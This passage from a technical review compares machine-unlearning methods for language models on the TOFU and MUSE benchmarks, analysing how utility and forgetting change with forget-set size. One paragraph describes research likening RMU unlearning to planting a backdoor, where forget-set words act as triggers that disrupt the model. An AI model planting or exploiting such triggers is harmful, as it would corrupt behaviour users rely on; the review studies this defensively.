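| **Average distance from chance alone** | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

For the larger model, the distance falls steadily as the forget set grows, and the dip disappears except for an excess of about 0.03 over chance on forget05, or six or seven questions in 200. That excess is too small to suggest that ten authors are harder to forget than twenty.

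The smaller model has no dip. Its forget quality falls from 0.92, a clear pass, to 0.02, a failure, while the distance barely changes. The distance is 0.06 below the average expected by chance on forget01 and 0.05 above it on forget10, so unlearning may get mildly worse as the forget set grows, but by much less than the change in p-values implies.

*Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports its main results on forget10 because unlearning became harder in its tests with every increase in forget-set size. As evidence, it cites lower forget quality and a sharper conflict with utility. The NPO results above show why forget quality is weak evidence that larger forget sets are harder to unlearn.

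Model utility is easier to compare between sizes. For both models, it drops from forget01 to forget05, then stays level on forget10 even though the run is twice as long. Gradient ascent without a retain term already reduces utility to 0.00 on forget05. NPO's utility could level off because its forgetting gradient weakens during training, or because the longer run includes more retained data.

These figures should not count as independent confirmation of other published baselines. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's figures for the existing methods are almost identical to the TOFU results published with Dorna and colleagues' code library. *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) compares its method with the same library results, which come from shared default settings rather than separate tuning for each method and size.

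### Bounded losses that fail on larger sets

If the lack of a lower bound on the loss were the main reason that unlearning damages a model, other losses with a lower bound should also limit the damage. DPO and SimNPO are two such losses, since neither can fall below zero. DPO can be used for unlearning by making a refusal such as "I don't know" the preferred answer. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri tested both losses on Llama-2-7B.

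| | forget01 | forget05 | forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with refusals, utility | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| DPO with refusals, KS distance | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| SimNPO, utility | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| SimNPO, KS distance | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

DPO loses nearly all its utility when the forget set grows from two authors to ten. Gradient difference, which has an unbounded loss, keeps a utility of 0.59 on the ten-author split. DPO's distance hardly changes with forget-set size, so the extra drop in utility doesn't come with better forgetting.

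The likely cause is that the model learns to refuse too much. Zhang and colleagues saw DPO models answer "I don't know" to commonsense questions. A refusal shares few words with the correct answer, so its wording score is very low, and one such score can pull down the harmonic mean. Interference probably makes this worse on larger forget sets. Every forget-set question trains the model toward nearly the same refusal, so the updates point in similar directions and add up, as aligned shifts do under gradient ascent. A floor on the loss does not prevent this. On Llama-3.2-1B, though, DPO's utility falls from 0.51 to 0.07 and then rises to 0.23, so the damage does not always grow with the forget set.

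KTO, another preference method, compares an answer's fall in probability with a measure of how far the model has drifted overall, and the version that Zhang and colleagues used also has a floor of zero. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, KTO-based methods failed on forget10 as completely as those based on gradient ascent.

SimNPO fails in the opposite way to DPO. Its utility stays at about 0.60, but on the larger splits its truth ratios hardly overlap with the reference model's. Gradient difference showed the same pattern. On forget01, SimNPO's distance is no better than the untouched model's.

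### SimNPO with its own settings

Fan and colleagues report nearly the reverse. With Llama-2-7B, SimNPO beat NPO on both splits they tested.

| | forget05, forget quality | forget05, utility | forget10, forget quality | forget10, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.56 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.54 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

SimNPO drops the comparison with the untouched model and uses the typical probability per token, *p* = *P*(*y* | *x*)^(1/|*y*|), where |*y*| is the number of tokens in the answer. The loss for one answer is (2/*β*) log(1 + *pᵝ*), and its gradient weight is

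$$W' = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2p^{\beta}}{1+p^{\beta}}$$

An experiment with uneven memorization shows why they made this change. They fine-tuned a model on only half of the forget05 questions, then unlearned both halves together. NPO scored 0.47 on the unseen half and 0.00 on the memorized half, while SimNPO scored 0.70 on both. NPO measures how far each answer's probability has dropped from its starting value, so it stops lowering the probability of a memorized answer while that answer is still fairly likely. TOFU's standard splits would mostly hide this weakness because every fictional author gets the same amount of fine-tuning.

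Their evidence about answer length is less convincing. On forget05, NPO scored 0.58 on the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 on the longer half. With 100 questions in each half, those scores correspond to distances of 0.11 and 0.09, a difference of two questions. They also argue that NPO needs fewer steps for longer answers, but their approximation holds only for answers much shorter than 1/*β* tokens, or ten tokens at *β* = 0.1. By their full formula, halving the typical token probability takes more than three times as many steps for an 80-token answer as for an 8-token one.

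SimNPO's lead over NPO in forget quality is also small when measured as a distance, at about four questions in 200 on forget05. Its lead in utility on forget10 is more substantial, at 0.62 against 0.55.

Model utility understates how much these runs damage answers about retained authors. The untouched model recovers 98% of the correct wording on those authors. After NPO, this falls to 47% on forget05 and 44% on forget10, while model utility falls only from 0.62 to 0.57 and 0.55. Scores on real authors and world facts, which make up two thirds of the utility average, hold steady or improve slightly. Gradient difference, which combines an unbounded loss with a retain term, recovers 42% and 48% on the two splits, so by this measure NPO protects retained authors no better. NPO does improve the match with the reference model on the forget set.

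The choice of *β* probably explains the gap between Fan and colleagues' SimNPO results and the results near the floor of forget quality. Fan and colleagues searched values from 1.5 to 3.5 on forget05 and from 2.5 to 5.5 on forget10, whereas NPO usually uses 0.1. The table omits the length factor from SimNPO's weight.

| Typical probability per token | *β* = 0.1 | *β* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
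| 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.000002 |

At *β* = 3, the weight on SimNPO's gradient falls almost to zero once the typical token has a probability of 0.1. At *β* = 0.1, the weight keeps three quarters of its strength even at a probability of 0.01, so SimNPO stays close to length-normalized gradient ascent throughout a TOFU run. Fan and colleagues confirmed on forget05 that forget quality falls towards zero when *β* is too small. If the SimNPO runs that scored near the floor used NPO's usual *β*, they are weak evidence about SimNPO itself.

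Tuning differed between methods and between forget-set sizes. Fan and colleagues allowed NPO up to 20 epochs on forget05 but only 10 on forget10. They gave SimNPO 10 epochs on both, but with a different range of *β* on each. Their results on the two splits therefore don't show how either method would behave with settings held fixed. Dorna and colleagues, who ranked SimNPO first on forget10, warn in a conference presentation that rankings are highly variable and depend heavily on tuning.

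### Eight methods tuned at every size

*Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (Koh, Baek and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on three models and tuned the forgetting weight separately for each split. The paper's method, entropy-guided token weighting (ETW), is gradient ascent with a retain term and a different weight on each token. It gives the most weight to tokens where the model spreads its probability over several plausible next words, since those tokens tend to contain the fact to be forgotten, and little to predictable words such as "the".

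Most methods passed the 0.05 threshold on forget01. On forget10, only NPO and ETW passed with Llama-3.2-1B and 3B, and only NPO passed with Llama-2-7B. The table shows three of the methods on the 1B model. The gradient ascent runs include a retain term, and utility loss is measured relative to the untouched model.

| Llama-3.2-1B | forget01 | forget05 | forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradient ascent** | | | |
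| Forgetting weight | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| KS distance | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Utility lost | 11.5% | 9.7% | 4.3% |
| **NPO** | | | |
| Forgetting weight | 20 | 600 | 200 |
| KS distance | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Utility lost | 7.3% | 9.6% | 6.6% |
| **ETW** | | | |
| Forgetting weight | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| KS distance | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Utility lost | 7.2% | 8.3% | 3.5% |

Gradient ascent does not collapse at any size here. It fails on forget10 with a distance of 0.13, close to the 0.10 needed to pass, and loses less utility than on forget01. The selected forgetting weight falls from 0.50 to 0.10 as the forget set grows, which fits the earlier argument that longer runs cause much of the damage. ETW's loss is also unbounded, since its weights redistribute the push to forget among tokens without reducing the total, yet it beats NPO on forget10 in both distance and utility.

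The forgetting weights suggest a more practical advantage for NPO. Koh and colleagues used *β* = 0.5, and with a forgetting weight *λ* and a retain weight of 1, the two terms have equal weight when an answer has fallen by

$$d = \frac{\log(2\lambda-1)}{\beta}$$

nats. This is 12 nats for a weight of 200 and 15 nats for 1,000. Making the weight five times larger thus lets each answer fall only about 3 nats further before the retain term takes over. The same change to gradient ascent makes its push five times stronger relative to the retain term for the whole run. An experimenter who has to use one setting at every size therefore takes a smaller risk with NPO.

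The failures on forget10 depend partly on how Koh and colleagues chose the settings. For each method, they picked the run with the lowest product of utility loss (in percent) and the negative base-10 logarithm of forget quality. This rule can select a run that clearly fails if the run loses very little utility. For gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, the chosen forget10 run lost 1.3% of utility and had a forget quality below 10⁻⁶, for a product of 8.2. A run that barely passed the threshold would have had a lower product only if it lost less than 6.3% of utility. Some failing methods may therefore have had a passing run that was not selected.

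Koh and colleagues also measured the average probability that each model gives to the tokens carrying the fact, which does not scale with the number of questions. On the 1B model, NPO left this probability 37% above the retrained model's on both forget10 and forget05, and 41% above it on forget01. On the 3B model, the excess was 29% on forget10, 37% on forget05 and 55% on forget01. With settings tuned for each size, the excess was largest on the smallest forget set, although NPO passed the forget quality test there on both models.

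Their appendix also shows that the released TOFU splits are nested. The forget05 split is the last 200 questions of forget10, and forget01 is the last 40, so an experimenter can score the same 40 questions at every size.

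## Representation methods and other bounded designs

Gradient ascent and NPO act on the probability of an answer, whereas representation misdirection (RMU) acts on activations, the vectors that each layer passes to the next. RMU's forgetting loss cannot fall below zero. DPO's loss also has a lower bound, yet utility still collapsed when the forget set covered ten authors, so a bound alone doesn't guarantee that a model stays useful. Results with RMU also support this, because two models reacted very differently to it at the same forget-set sizes.

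### Steering activations to a random point

The experimenter picks one layer, draws a random vector *u* of length 1 and chooses a scale *c*. Training then moves that layer's activations on forget-set text towards the single point *cu*. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\|h(x)-c\,u\|^2 \;+\; \alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\|h(x)-h_0(x)\|^2$$

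where *h* is the current activation at the chosen layer and *h*₀ is the untouched model's activation for the same text. The first term is the squared distance to the target on forget data. The second is the retain term, which starts at zero and grows as activations on retained text drift from their original values.

This loss doesn't depend on the words the model writes. The model loses the fact because its later layers receive a vector that has little to do with the question. In the version that Dorna and colleagues tuned, training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, so the later layers can't adapt to the new vectors. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the target layer, the trained layers and the scale *c* independently. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) uses typical values, steering layer 7, training layers 5 to 7 and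 setting *c* to 10 or 15, depending on the task.

For each token, the gradient of the forget term with respect to the activation *h* is 2(*h* − *cu*). It shrinks in proportion to the distance between *h* and the target *cu* and reaches zero at the target, whereas the gradient in gradient ascent stays at full strength.

Dang and colleagues generate the random target direction *u* by drawing every entry between 0 and 1, then scaling the vector to length 1. Because all entries are positive, two such vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, where 1 would mean the same direction. Repeating a run with a new vector therefore tests only a modest change of target.

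The scale causes more trouble. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) points out that the length of an activation depends on the input and the layer, while *c* is fixed. Suppose a typical activation has length 5 at an early layer and 50 at a late one. With *c* = 10, RMU doubles the length at the early layer and cuts it to a fifth at the late one. Adaptive RMU replaces the target with

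$$\beta\,\|h_0(x)\|\,u$$

so the target length follows the untouched model's activation. With *β* = 2, the two targets have lengths 10 and 100. The experimenter still has to choose *β*, and the direction is as arbitrary as before.

Dang and colleagues also connect RMU to methods that raise the loss on forget-set answers. Adding random noise with variance *μ* in every direction to an activation raises the expected loss by about (*μ*/2) Tr(*H*), where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to that activation. This increase is fixed for a given amount of noise, whereas gradient ascent can raise the loss without limit. The connection is loose because the approximation requires small noise and positive curvature, and RMU's target can lie far from the original activation.

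### RMU on two, ten and twenty authors

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report the following results for RMU.

| | forget01 | forget05 | forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-7B** | | | |
| Forget quality | 0.41 | 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.0 × 10⁻²¹ |
| KS distance | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Model utility | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Average truth ratio | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Average truth ratio, reference model | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
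| **Llama-3.2-1B** | | | |
| Forget quality | 0.17 | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| KS distance | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Model utility | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Average truth ratio | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Average truth ratio, reference model | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 |

On Llama-2-7B, RMU passes the test on two authors and keeps nearly all of the model's utility, but after unlearning ten authors the model is useless. The paper describes RMU as preserving utility well but forgetting incompletely. The Llama-2-7B figures for forget05 and forget10 contradict the claim about utility, though it is supported by the figures for the smaller model, where utility stays at 0.59, almost the level before unlearning.

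The paper's additional tests also contradict the main table. On five random forget sets of the forget05 size, again with Llama-2-7B, RMU has an average utility of 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.02. In tests with reworded, multi-step and foreign-language questions, its utility is between 0.56 and 0.58. Because the five draws vary so little, the choice of authors to forget cannot plausibly explain a drop in utility from 0.58 to 0.02. Either the runs had different settings or one of the figures is wrong. The main-table figures almost match those of Dorna and colleagues' code library, so they are probably a real result of the library's default settings.

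The claim of incomplete forgetting doesn't fit the tables either. The average truth ratio here appears to use the smaller of *R* and 1/*R* for each question, so a value of 1 means the model assigns equal probability to right and wrong answers. Before unlearning, both models average about 0.5 on the two larger splits. The reference models average between 0.64 and 0.69, and RMU raises the average to about 0.8. RMU therefore seems to remove even some of the preferences between answers that a model has without any knowledge of the author. On forget05, the KS distance of 0.33 is only a little below the untouched models' 0.39, but RMU's models probably differ from the reference models in the opposite direction.

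Because model utility is a harmonic mean, a score of 0.02 does not show whether the larger model lost one ability or all of them. Reporting all nine measurements would help identify the cause. If the model lost only knowledge of the retained invented authors, that would suggest the cause was their resemblance to the forgotten ones, rather than the general disruption of the network suggested by a loss of world facts as well.

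### Method or settings

Forgetting ten authors with RMU does not always ruin a model, since the smaller model keeps its utility on the same splits. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) ran RMU on TOFU with the library's default settings and Llama-3.1-8B. That model scored 0.99 on the retain set and 0.93 on general knowledge. These are not TOFU's own scores and do not cover a range of sizes, but they show that the defaults do not ruin every large model.

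In the same test, after RMU, the model's answers to direct questions about the forgotten authors scored 0.0001 for plausibility and 4.0 for leakage. On indirect questions, plausibility rose to 0.50 and leakage to 14.6. RMU apparently disrupts the model most when a question resembles the training text.

Tuning changes the results considerably. Dorna and colleagues tuned RMU on forget10 with Llama-3.2-1B, trying three learning rates, three layers, and scales of 1, 10 and 100. RMU came second of eight methods in their main ranking, with 0.52 against SimNPO's 0.53, but its utility score was only 0.61 of the untouched model's. That score combines TOFU's model utility with the fluency of answers to forget-set questions. If RMU kept 98% of model utility, as it did in Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's run on the same model and split, a fluency of 0.44 would produce a score of 0.61. Much of the apparent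 damage could therefore come from garbled answers about forgotten authors.

Rezaei and colleagues' tuned runs give the clearest evidence on forgetting. RMU's distance of about 0.04 on forget10 shows that, with suitable settings, it can match the reference model's truth ratios on twenty authors.

*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) reports a sweep on Llama-2-7B scored by extraction strength, where a higher value means the model has memorized more of the text. The table shows one set of runs that used the same value of RMU's tuning setting, apparently the scale, on every split.

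| Llama-2-7B, extraction strength | forget01 | forget05 | forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set, before unlearning | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Forget set, after RMU | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Retained data, before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Retained data, after RMU | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The loss on retained data hardly grows as the forget set gets larger, although much of the forgotten text remains extractable. Some of this stability may be an artifact of the comparison procedure. Dorna and colleagues describe a procedure of this kind as calibrating methods by merging models, and the merging could itself keep the retained score from falling.

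The same source shows that RMU can fail abruptly. With Phi-1.5 on forget10, a setting of 4 left extraction strength on retained data at its original level of 0.44, while a setting of 10 reduced every score to zero. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) found a similarly abrupt change when removing hazardous knowledge from Llama-3-8B, with most combinations of settings either leaving the model unaffected or badly harming its utility. The search covered layers 3 to 17 and runs of 100 to 300 batches, and layer 3 with 250 batches worked best.

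The default settings therefore most likely caused Llama-2-7B's collapse on ten authors. This is still a problem for a developer who uses the same settings for every forget-set size, because those settings looked excellent on two authors.

### Why more authors could make RMU fail

A likely cause is that forgotten and retained questions produce similar activations. Consider the extreme case in which a question about Ottla Brenning and one about a retained author both produce the activation *h* at the chosen layer. RMU tries to move this activation to *cu* for one question and to keep it in place for the other. If the retain term has *α* times the weight of the forget term, the loss is lowest at

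$$z = \frac{c\,u+\alpha h}{1+\alpha}$$

With equal weights, the representations of both questions end up halfway to the random target, whereas with *α* = 8 they move only a ninth of the way. The loss has a minimum in both cases, but with equal weights the model at that minimum has lost its knowledge of the retained author too.

Unlearning can change a model's output on one question and preserve it on a similar one, but this requires a large weight change. In a single linear layer, the smallest weight change that moves one output to the target and leaves the other unchanged is proportional to 1/sin *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the layer's two inputs. This factor is 1.2 at a cosine similarity of 0.5, 2.3 at 0.9 and 7.1 at 0.99. With more authors in the forget set, a retained question is more likely to have a close neighbour among the forgotten ones. This explanation is untested because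 the RMU results above do not include these angles, which could be measured in one pass over the data with the model before unlearning.

The formula also suggests why the defaults could suit one model and ruin another. The version of RMU in Dorna and colleagues' library weights both terms equally, while *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* weighted the retain term four times as heavily as the forget term on one task and eight times as heavily on another. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) found in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* that the best weight varied substantially between models and datasets. When they let training adjust the weight in a related method for removing toxic language, the final values ranged from 0.41 to 78 across four models of similar size.

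Dang and colleagues offer an explanation with more direct evidence. They compare unlearning to planting a backdoor in a model. Training ties words from the forget set to the random target, and those words then disrupt the model when they appear in harmless questions. In their experiments, even one such word in a retained question made unlearned models misbehave. Adding small random noise to activations on retained text during training made the models more robust without weakening the forgetting. A larger forget set contains more distinct words, so more retained questions should include at least one of them, but Dang and colleagues did not test this prediction.

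Run length is the other possible explanation, since the forget01 run takes only about 12 steps and may end before the damage starts. Evaluating the forget05 run at step 12 would be an easy first check, and running forget01 for as many steps as forget05 would be a stronger one.

Unlearning can still damage the abilities a model should retain, even when the loss is more tightly bounded. Atil and colleagues replaced both squared distances with cosine distances, which range from 0 to 2, and tested the modified method on hazardous knowledge. It had the best score for balancing forgetting with retained ability on three of four models, but scored 0.00 on Llama-3.1-8B. Adaptive RMU scored 0.00 on Mistral-7B. The models scored between 0.27 and 0.30 before any unlearning, so a zero almost certainly means that retained accuracy had fallen to the level of guessing.

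### A bounded divergence

A different approach is to give the model a definite answer to produce and to limit how strongly training can pull it there. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, do this with a method called JensUn. For each forget-set answer, they build a target of the same length by repeating "No idea". They then minimize the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's next-token distribution *P* and the target distribution *Q*, which puts all its probability on the right token of the refusal:

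$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Unlike the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence has an upper limit of log 2 per token. The retain term applies the Jensen-Shannon divergence to the current and original models' predictions on retained text.

Ordinary training on refusals also has a floor of zero, so the floor is not what distinguishes JensUn. The difference lies in the gradient when the refusal is still unlikely. If the model gives the next refusal token a probability *q*, Singh and colleagues prove that the total size of the gradient on the model's output scores is 2(1 − *q*) for ordinary training and

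$$q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

for JensUn.

| Probability of the refusal token | Ordinary refusal training | JensUn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.00 | 0.0009 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.22 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

At the start of unlearning, the model still matches its original self on retained text, so the retain term has zero gradient. The gradient from ordinary refusal training is largest at this point. Singh and colleagues measured a large early loss of utility under the Kullback-Leibler version, from which the model did not recover, while JensUn's forget and retain gradients stayed close in size throughout. An optimizer such as AdamW would rescale a small first gradient to a normal step, so JensUn's advantage probably comes more from the balance between the two terms after that step than from a small first gradient.

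Singh and colleagues tested JensUn on two datasets other than TOFU. One, which they built, contains little-known facts. The other, RWKU, is for testing whether a model can forget famous people and other well-known subjects. They count a fact as forgotten only if a language model acting as judge finds no correct answer to any of several rewordings of the question. By this worst-case measure, JensUn reduced Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on their own dataset to 0%. It also kept the quality of general answers closer to the original model's than the other methods compared did. They also tested removing 20 RWKU subjects at once.

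None of these results shows how utility changes across TOFU's three forget-set sizes. JensUn would be worth testing at all three, because it trains the model towards the same words on every forget-set question, as did the DPO runs that collapsed when forgetting ten authors.

### Bounded weight changes

*Stable Forgetting* leaves the loss unbounded and limits the weights. The method applies gradient difference through low-rank adapters. These freeze the original weights *W*₀ and train two small matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product is the weight change. *Stable Forgetting* passes every entry of that product through a bounded function φ:

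$$W = W_0 + \phi(AB^\top)$$

When φ is the hyperbolic tangent, no weight can move more than 1 from its original value. The alternative is a sine, sin(*ωAB*ᵀ), with an adjustable frequency *ω*. The method constrains only the feed-forward layers, because weights and gradients grew far more there than in the attention layers. It doesn't work with full fine-tuning, because applying φ to the pretrained weights themselves would destroy what the model had learned.

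It is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from the bound. In the full fine-tuning runs on forget10, a weight could move by only about 6 × 10⁻⁴ in five epochs, so a limit of 1 would have had no effect. Adapter training can move weights further, but high-frequency sines also did better than other bounded functions. A high frequency raises the rank of the weight change as well, which lets a small adapter make more varied adjustments. *Stable Forgetting* includes a comparison with ReLU, an unbounded function, to support the need for a bound. However, ReLU also turns every negative entry into zero, so the adapter cannot lower any weight.

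The main TOFU comparison uses TOFU's own scores but covers only one size, forget10, with Phi-1.5, so it does not show whether utility stays flat as the forget set grows. The method's forget quality is orders of magnitude higher than that of competing adapter methods, but on 400 questions, reducing the KS distance from 0.20 to 0.15 is enough to raise it by a factor of about 1,100.

### Smoothed attention

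Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, tested their method on all three TOFU splits. They start from the attention mechanism, through which a model decides how much each earlier token should influence the next one. Each attention head scores the earlier tokens and turns the scores into shares that sum to 1. Dividing the scores by a temperature *τ* above 1 makes the shares more even:

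$$\text{Attention}=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\tau\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here *QK*ᵀ contains the scores, *d* is the length of the vectors used to compute them, and *V* holds the information the head passes on. Suppose the model is about to name the occupation of Ottla Brenning's mother, and one head gives scores of 4, 2 and 0 to "Brenning", "mother" and "is". "Brenning" gets 87% of the attention at the normal temperature of 1, 67% at 2, and 51% at 4. At higher temperatures, the head therefore passes on less information about whose mother the question concerns.

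A frozen copy of the model with smoothed attention serves as the teacher. Training moves the real model's predictions on forget-set answers towards the teacher's, while a retain term protects other text. The loss reaches zero when the two models agree. The target is a working language model, unlike RMU's random point. To check this, Zare Zade and colleagues measured the teacher's predictions separately for words that carry facts and for grammatical words such as "is" and "the". As they raised the attention temperature, the teacher became much worse at predicting the factual words and only slightly worse at the grammatical ones. At very high temperatures the teacher becomes incoherent, and the loss would train the real model to be incoherent too.

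Their two scores, model utility and forget efficacy, are percentages, and neither is computed as in TOFU. Model utility is a harmonic mean that adds similarity of meaning, logical consistency and variety of wording to TOFU's three measurements. Forget efficacy combines five measurements on the forget set without a reference model, so it does not shrink automatically as questions are added, but excessive forgetting can raise it. Before unlearning, model utility is about 76 and forget efficacy about 3 on every split. All rows in the table except the last use ordinary training on retained data as the retain term.

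| Forgetting loss | Utility, forget01 | Utility, forget05 | Utility, forget10 | Efficacy, forget01 | Efficacy, forget05 | Efficacy, forget10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention smoothing | 76.8 | 73.6 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 77.6 | 78.7 |
| NPO | 64.1 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 71.1 | 73.3 | 73.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 66.6 | 29.3 | 50.3 | 69.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Maximum entropy | 72.5 | 75.0 | 73.4 | 75.0 | 70.2 | 46.0 |
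| Refusals | 66.9 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 61.0 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| Refusals, retain term AP | 75.7 | 75.2 | 74.2 | 60.3 | 60.9 | 61.3 |

With attention smoothing, utility drops by about three points as the forget set grows from two to ten authors, then stays level. Among these designs, this is the best evidence that utility can stay nearly flat while forgetting remains strong. However, Zare Zade and colleagues choose the temperature for each task, so the result may not hold if one temperature is used for every size.

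Maximum entropy, which trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about forget-set answers, preserves utility just as well, but its forget efficacy falls from 75 to 46. Measured by utility alone, the two methods would appear equally insensitive to size.

Utility in the two refusal rows depends heavily on the retain term. Both methods train the model to say that it doesn't know, with the same loss and the same floor. Utility falls to zero on ten authors with ordinary training on retained data, but stays at 75 with the alternative retain term. A sweep that compares bounded and unbounded losses therefore has to use the same retain term for both. Otherwise, the floor may appear to provide protection that comes from the retained data.

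## The MUSE scalability test on news articles

TOFU's largest standard split contains 400 short answers, while the MUSE size sweep removes whole news articles. Lee and colleagues tested six methods on Llama-2-7B: gradient ascent and NPO, each alone or with one of two retain terms. The retain terms are ordinary training on retained articles, as in gradient difference, and a KL penalty.

MUSE tested four forget sets, from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and scored only retained utility. Utility fell as the forget set grew and was lowest at the largest size. MUSE reports these results only as plotted curves, with no values in the text, so the size of the fall is hard to compare with other sweeps.

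### Steps at each size

Each training step processes 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 65,536 tokens. The two middle sizes in the table are estimates based on even spacing, since Lee and colleagues give only the smallest and largest. The last row shows a hypothetical model that starts at a utility of 55 and loses one point per step, whatever the forget set contains.

| Forget set, tokens | 0.8 million | 1.7 million | 2.5 million | 3.3 million |
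|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in one epoch | 12 | 25 | 38 | 50 |
| Steps in ten epochs | 120 | 250 | 380 | 500 |
| Hypothetical utility after one epoch | 43 | 30 | 17 | 5 |

Utility falls steeply in the last row because the model takes more steps, although forget-set size has no effect of its own. The published curves could have the same cause, because the learning rate is constant and the largest forget set gets four times as many steps per epoch as the smallest.

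A control run would take little compute. It could run the four methods with a retain term for 500 steps on the smallest set, which would add about four hours on eight A40 graphics cards. Ten epochs of all six methods at all four sizes would take about 14 hours on the same hardware, not counting evaluation. A step takes between 4.1 seconds for gradient ascent and 9.1 seconds for NPO with the KL penalty. If utility fell as far in the control run as on the largest set, the number of articles would have little effect on the loss of utility.

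In TOFU, longer runs train the model more on some of the answers that count towards model utility, because the retain term includes them. Lee and colleagues instead take the retain term's articles from a separate set of 1.6 million tokens, which does not overlap with the articles they use to measure utility, so longer runs do not train the model directly on the test material. This may be one reason why utility falls as the forget set grows in the news test, while gradient difference preserved utility on TOFU's larger splits.

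The separate set is small for the largest runs. If training draws one retained sequence for every forget-set sequence, ten epochs go through the separate set about five times at the smallest forget-set size and 21 times at the largest.

### How much text the benchmark contains

Lee and colleagues' paper gives conflicting corpus sizes. Its comparison with TOFU lists forget sets of 0.8 million tokens for news and 3.3 million for books. A table of examples gives 0.8 and 1.1 million, and the detailed dataset statistics give 3.3 and 1.1 million.

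The figure of 3.3 million tokens for books is almost certainly a misplaced news figure. The Harry Potter series has only about 1.1 million words, and the benchmark sets aside 0.6 million tokens of it as unseen text. The detailed statistics also add up to the benchmark's stated total of 6.5 million tokens, with 3.3 million forgotten and 1.6 million retained for news, and 1.1 million forgotten and 0.5 million retained for books.

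Lee and colleagues' main results cover a single news forget set, and it is less clear which size they used. Their description of the sweep implies that 0.8 million tokens was the standard size and that they collected more articles to extend it. But *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (Klochkov, 2025) treats the standard news forget set as 3.3 million tokens. The instructions for Lee and colleagues' released code do not show which size is right. They list news models saved 102 steps apart, which would fit one epoch on 3.3 million tokens with 16 sequences per step, or one on 0.8 million with four. Neither batch size matches the 32 sequences reported in the paper.

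The paper's figure of 0.15 million tokens for TOFU must refer to the whole dataset, although one table labels it as the forget set. Across all 4,000 question-answer pairs, it averages about 38 tokens per pair, which is plausible for a short question and answer, whereas across the 400 pairs in forget10 it would average 375. The forget10 split therefore has roughly 15,000 tokens. Lee and colleagues describe their corpus as 22 times larger than TOFU, based on 3.3 million tokens against 0.15 million. The largest news forget set is about 220 times larger than forget10 alone.

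The two sweeps are much closer in the number of training steps. One epoch on 3.3 million tokens takes 50 steps, fewer than the 62 steps in five epochs of forget10. A "large scale" result in MUSE may therefore involve no more weight updates than a result on twenty TOFU authors, although each update covers far more text.

### Gradient ascent and NPO at the floor

The main results show why only some of the six curves are very informative about forget-set size. The table gives Lee and colleagues' scores on news, from 0 to 100, and the epoch they report for each method.

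| | Verbatim recall, forget set | Answers, forget set | Retained utility | Epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | – |
| Reference model | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| Gradient ascent, ordinary retain training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 7 |
| Gradient ascent, KL penalty | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | 10 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1 |
| NPO, ordinary retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 10 |
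| NPO, KL penalty | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | 10 |

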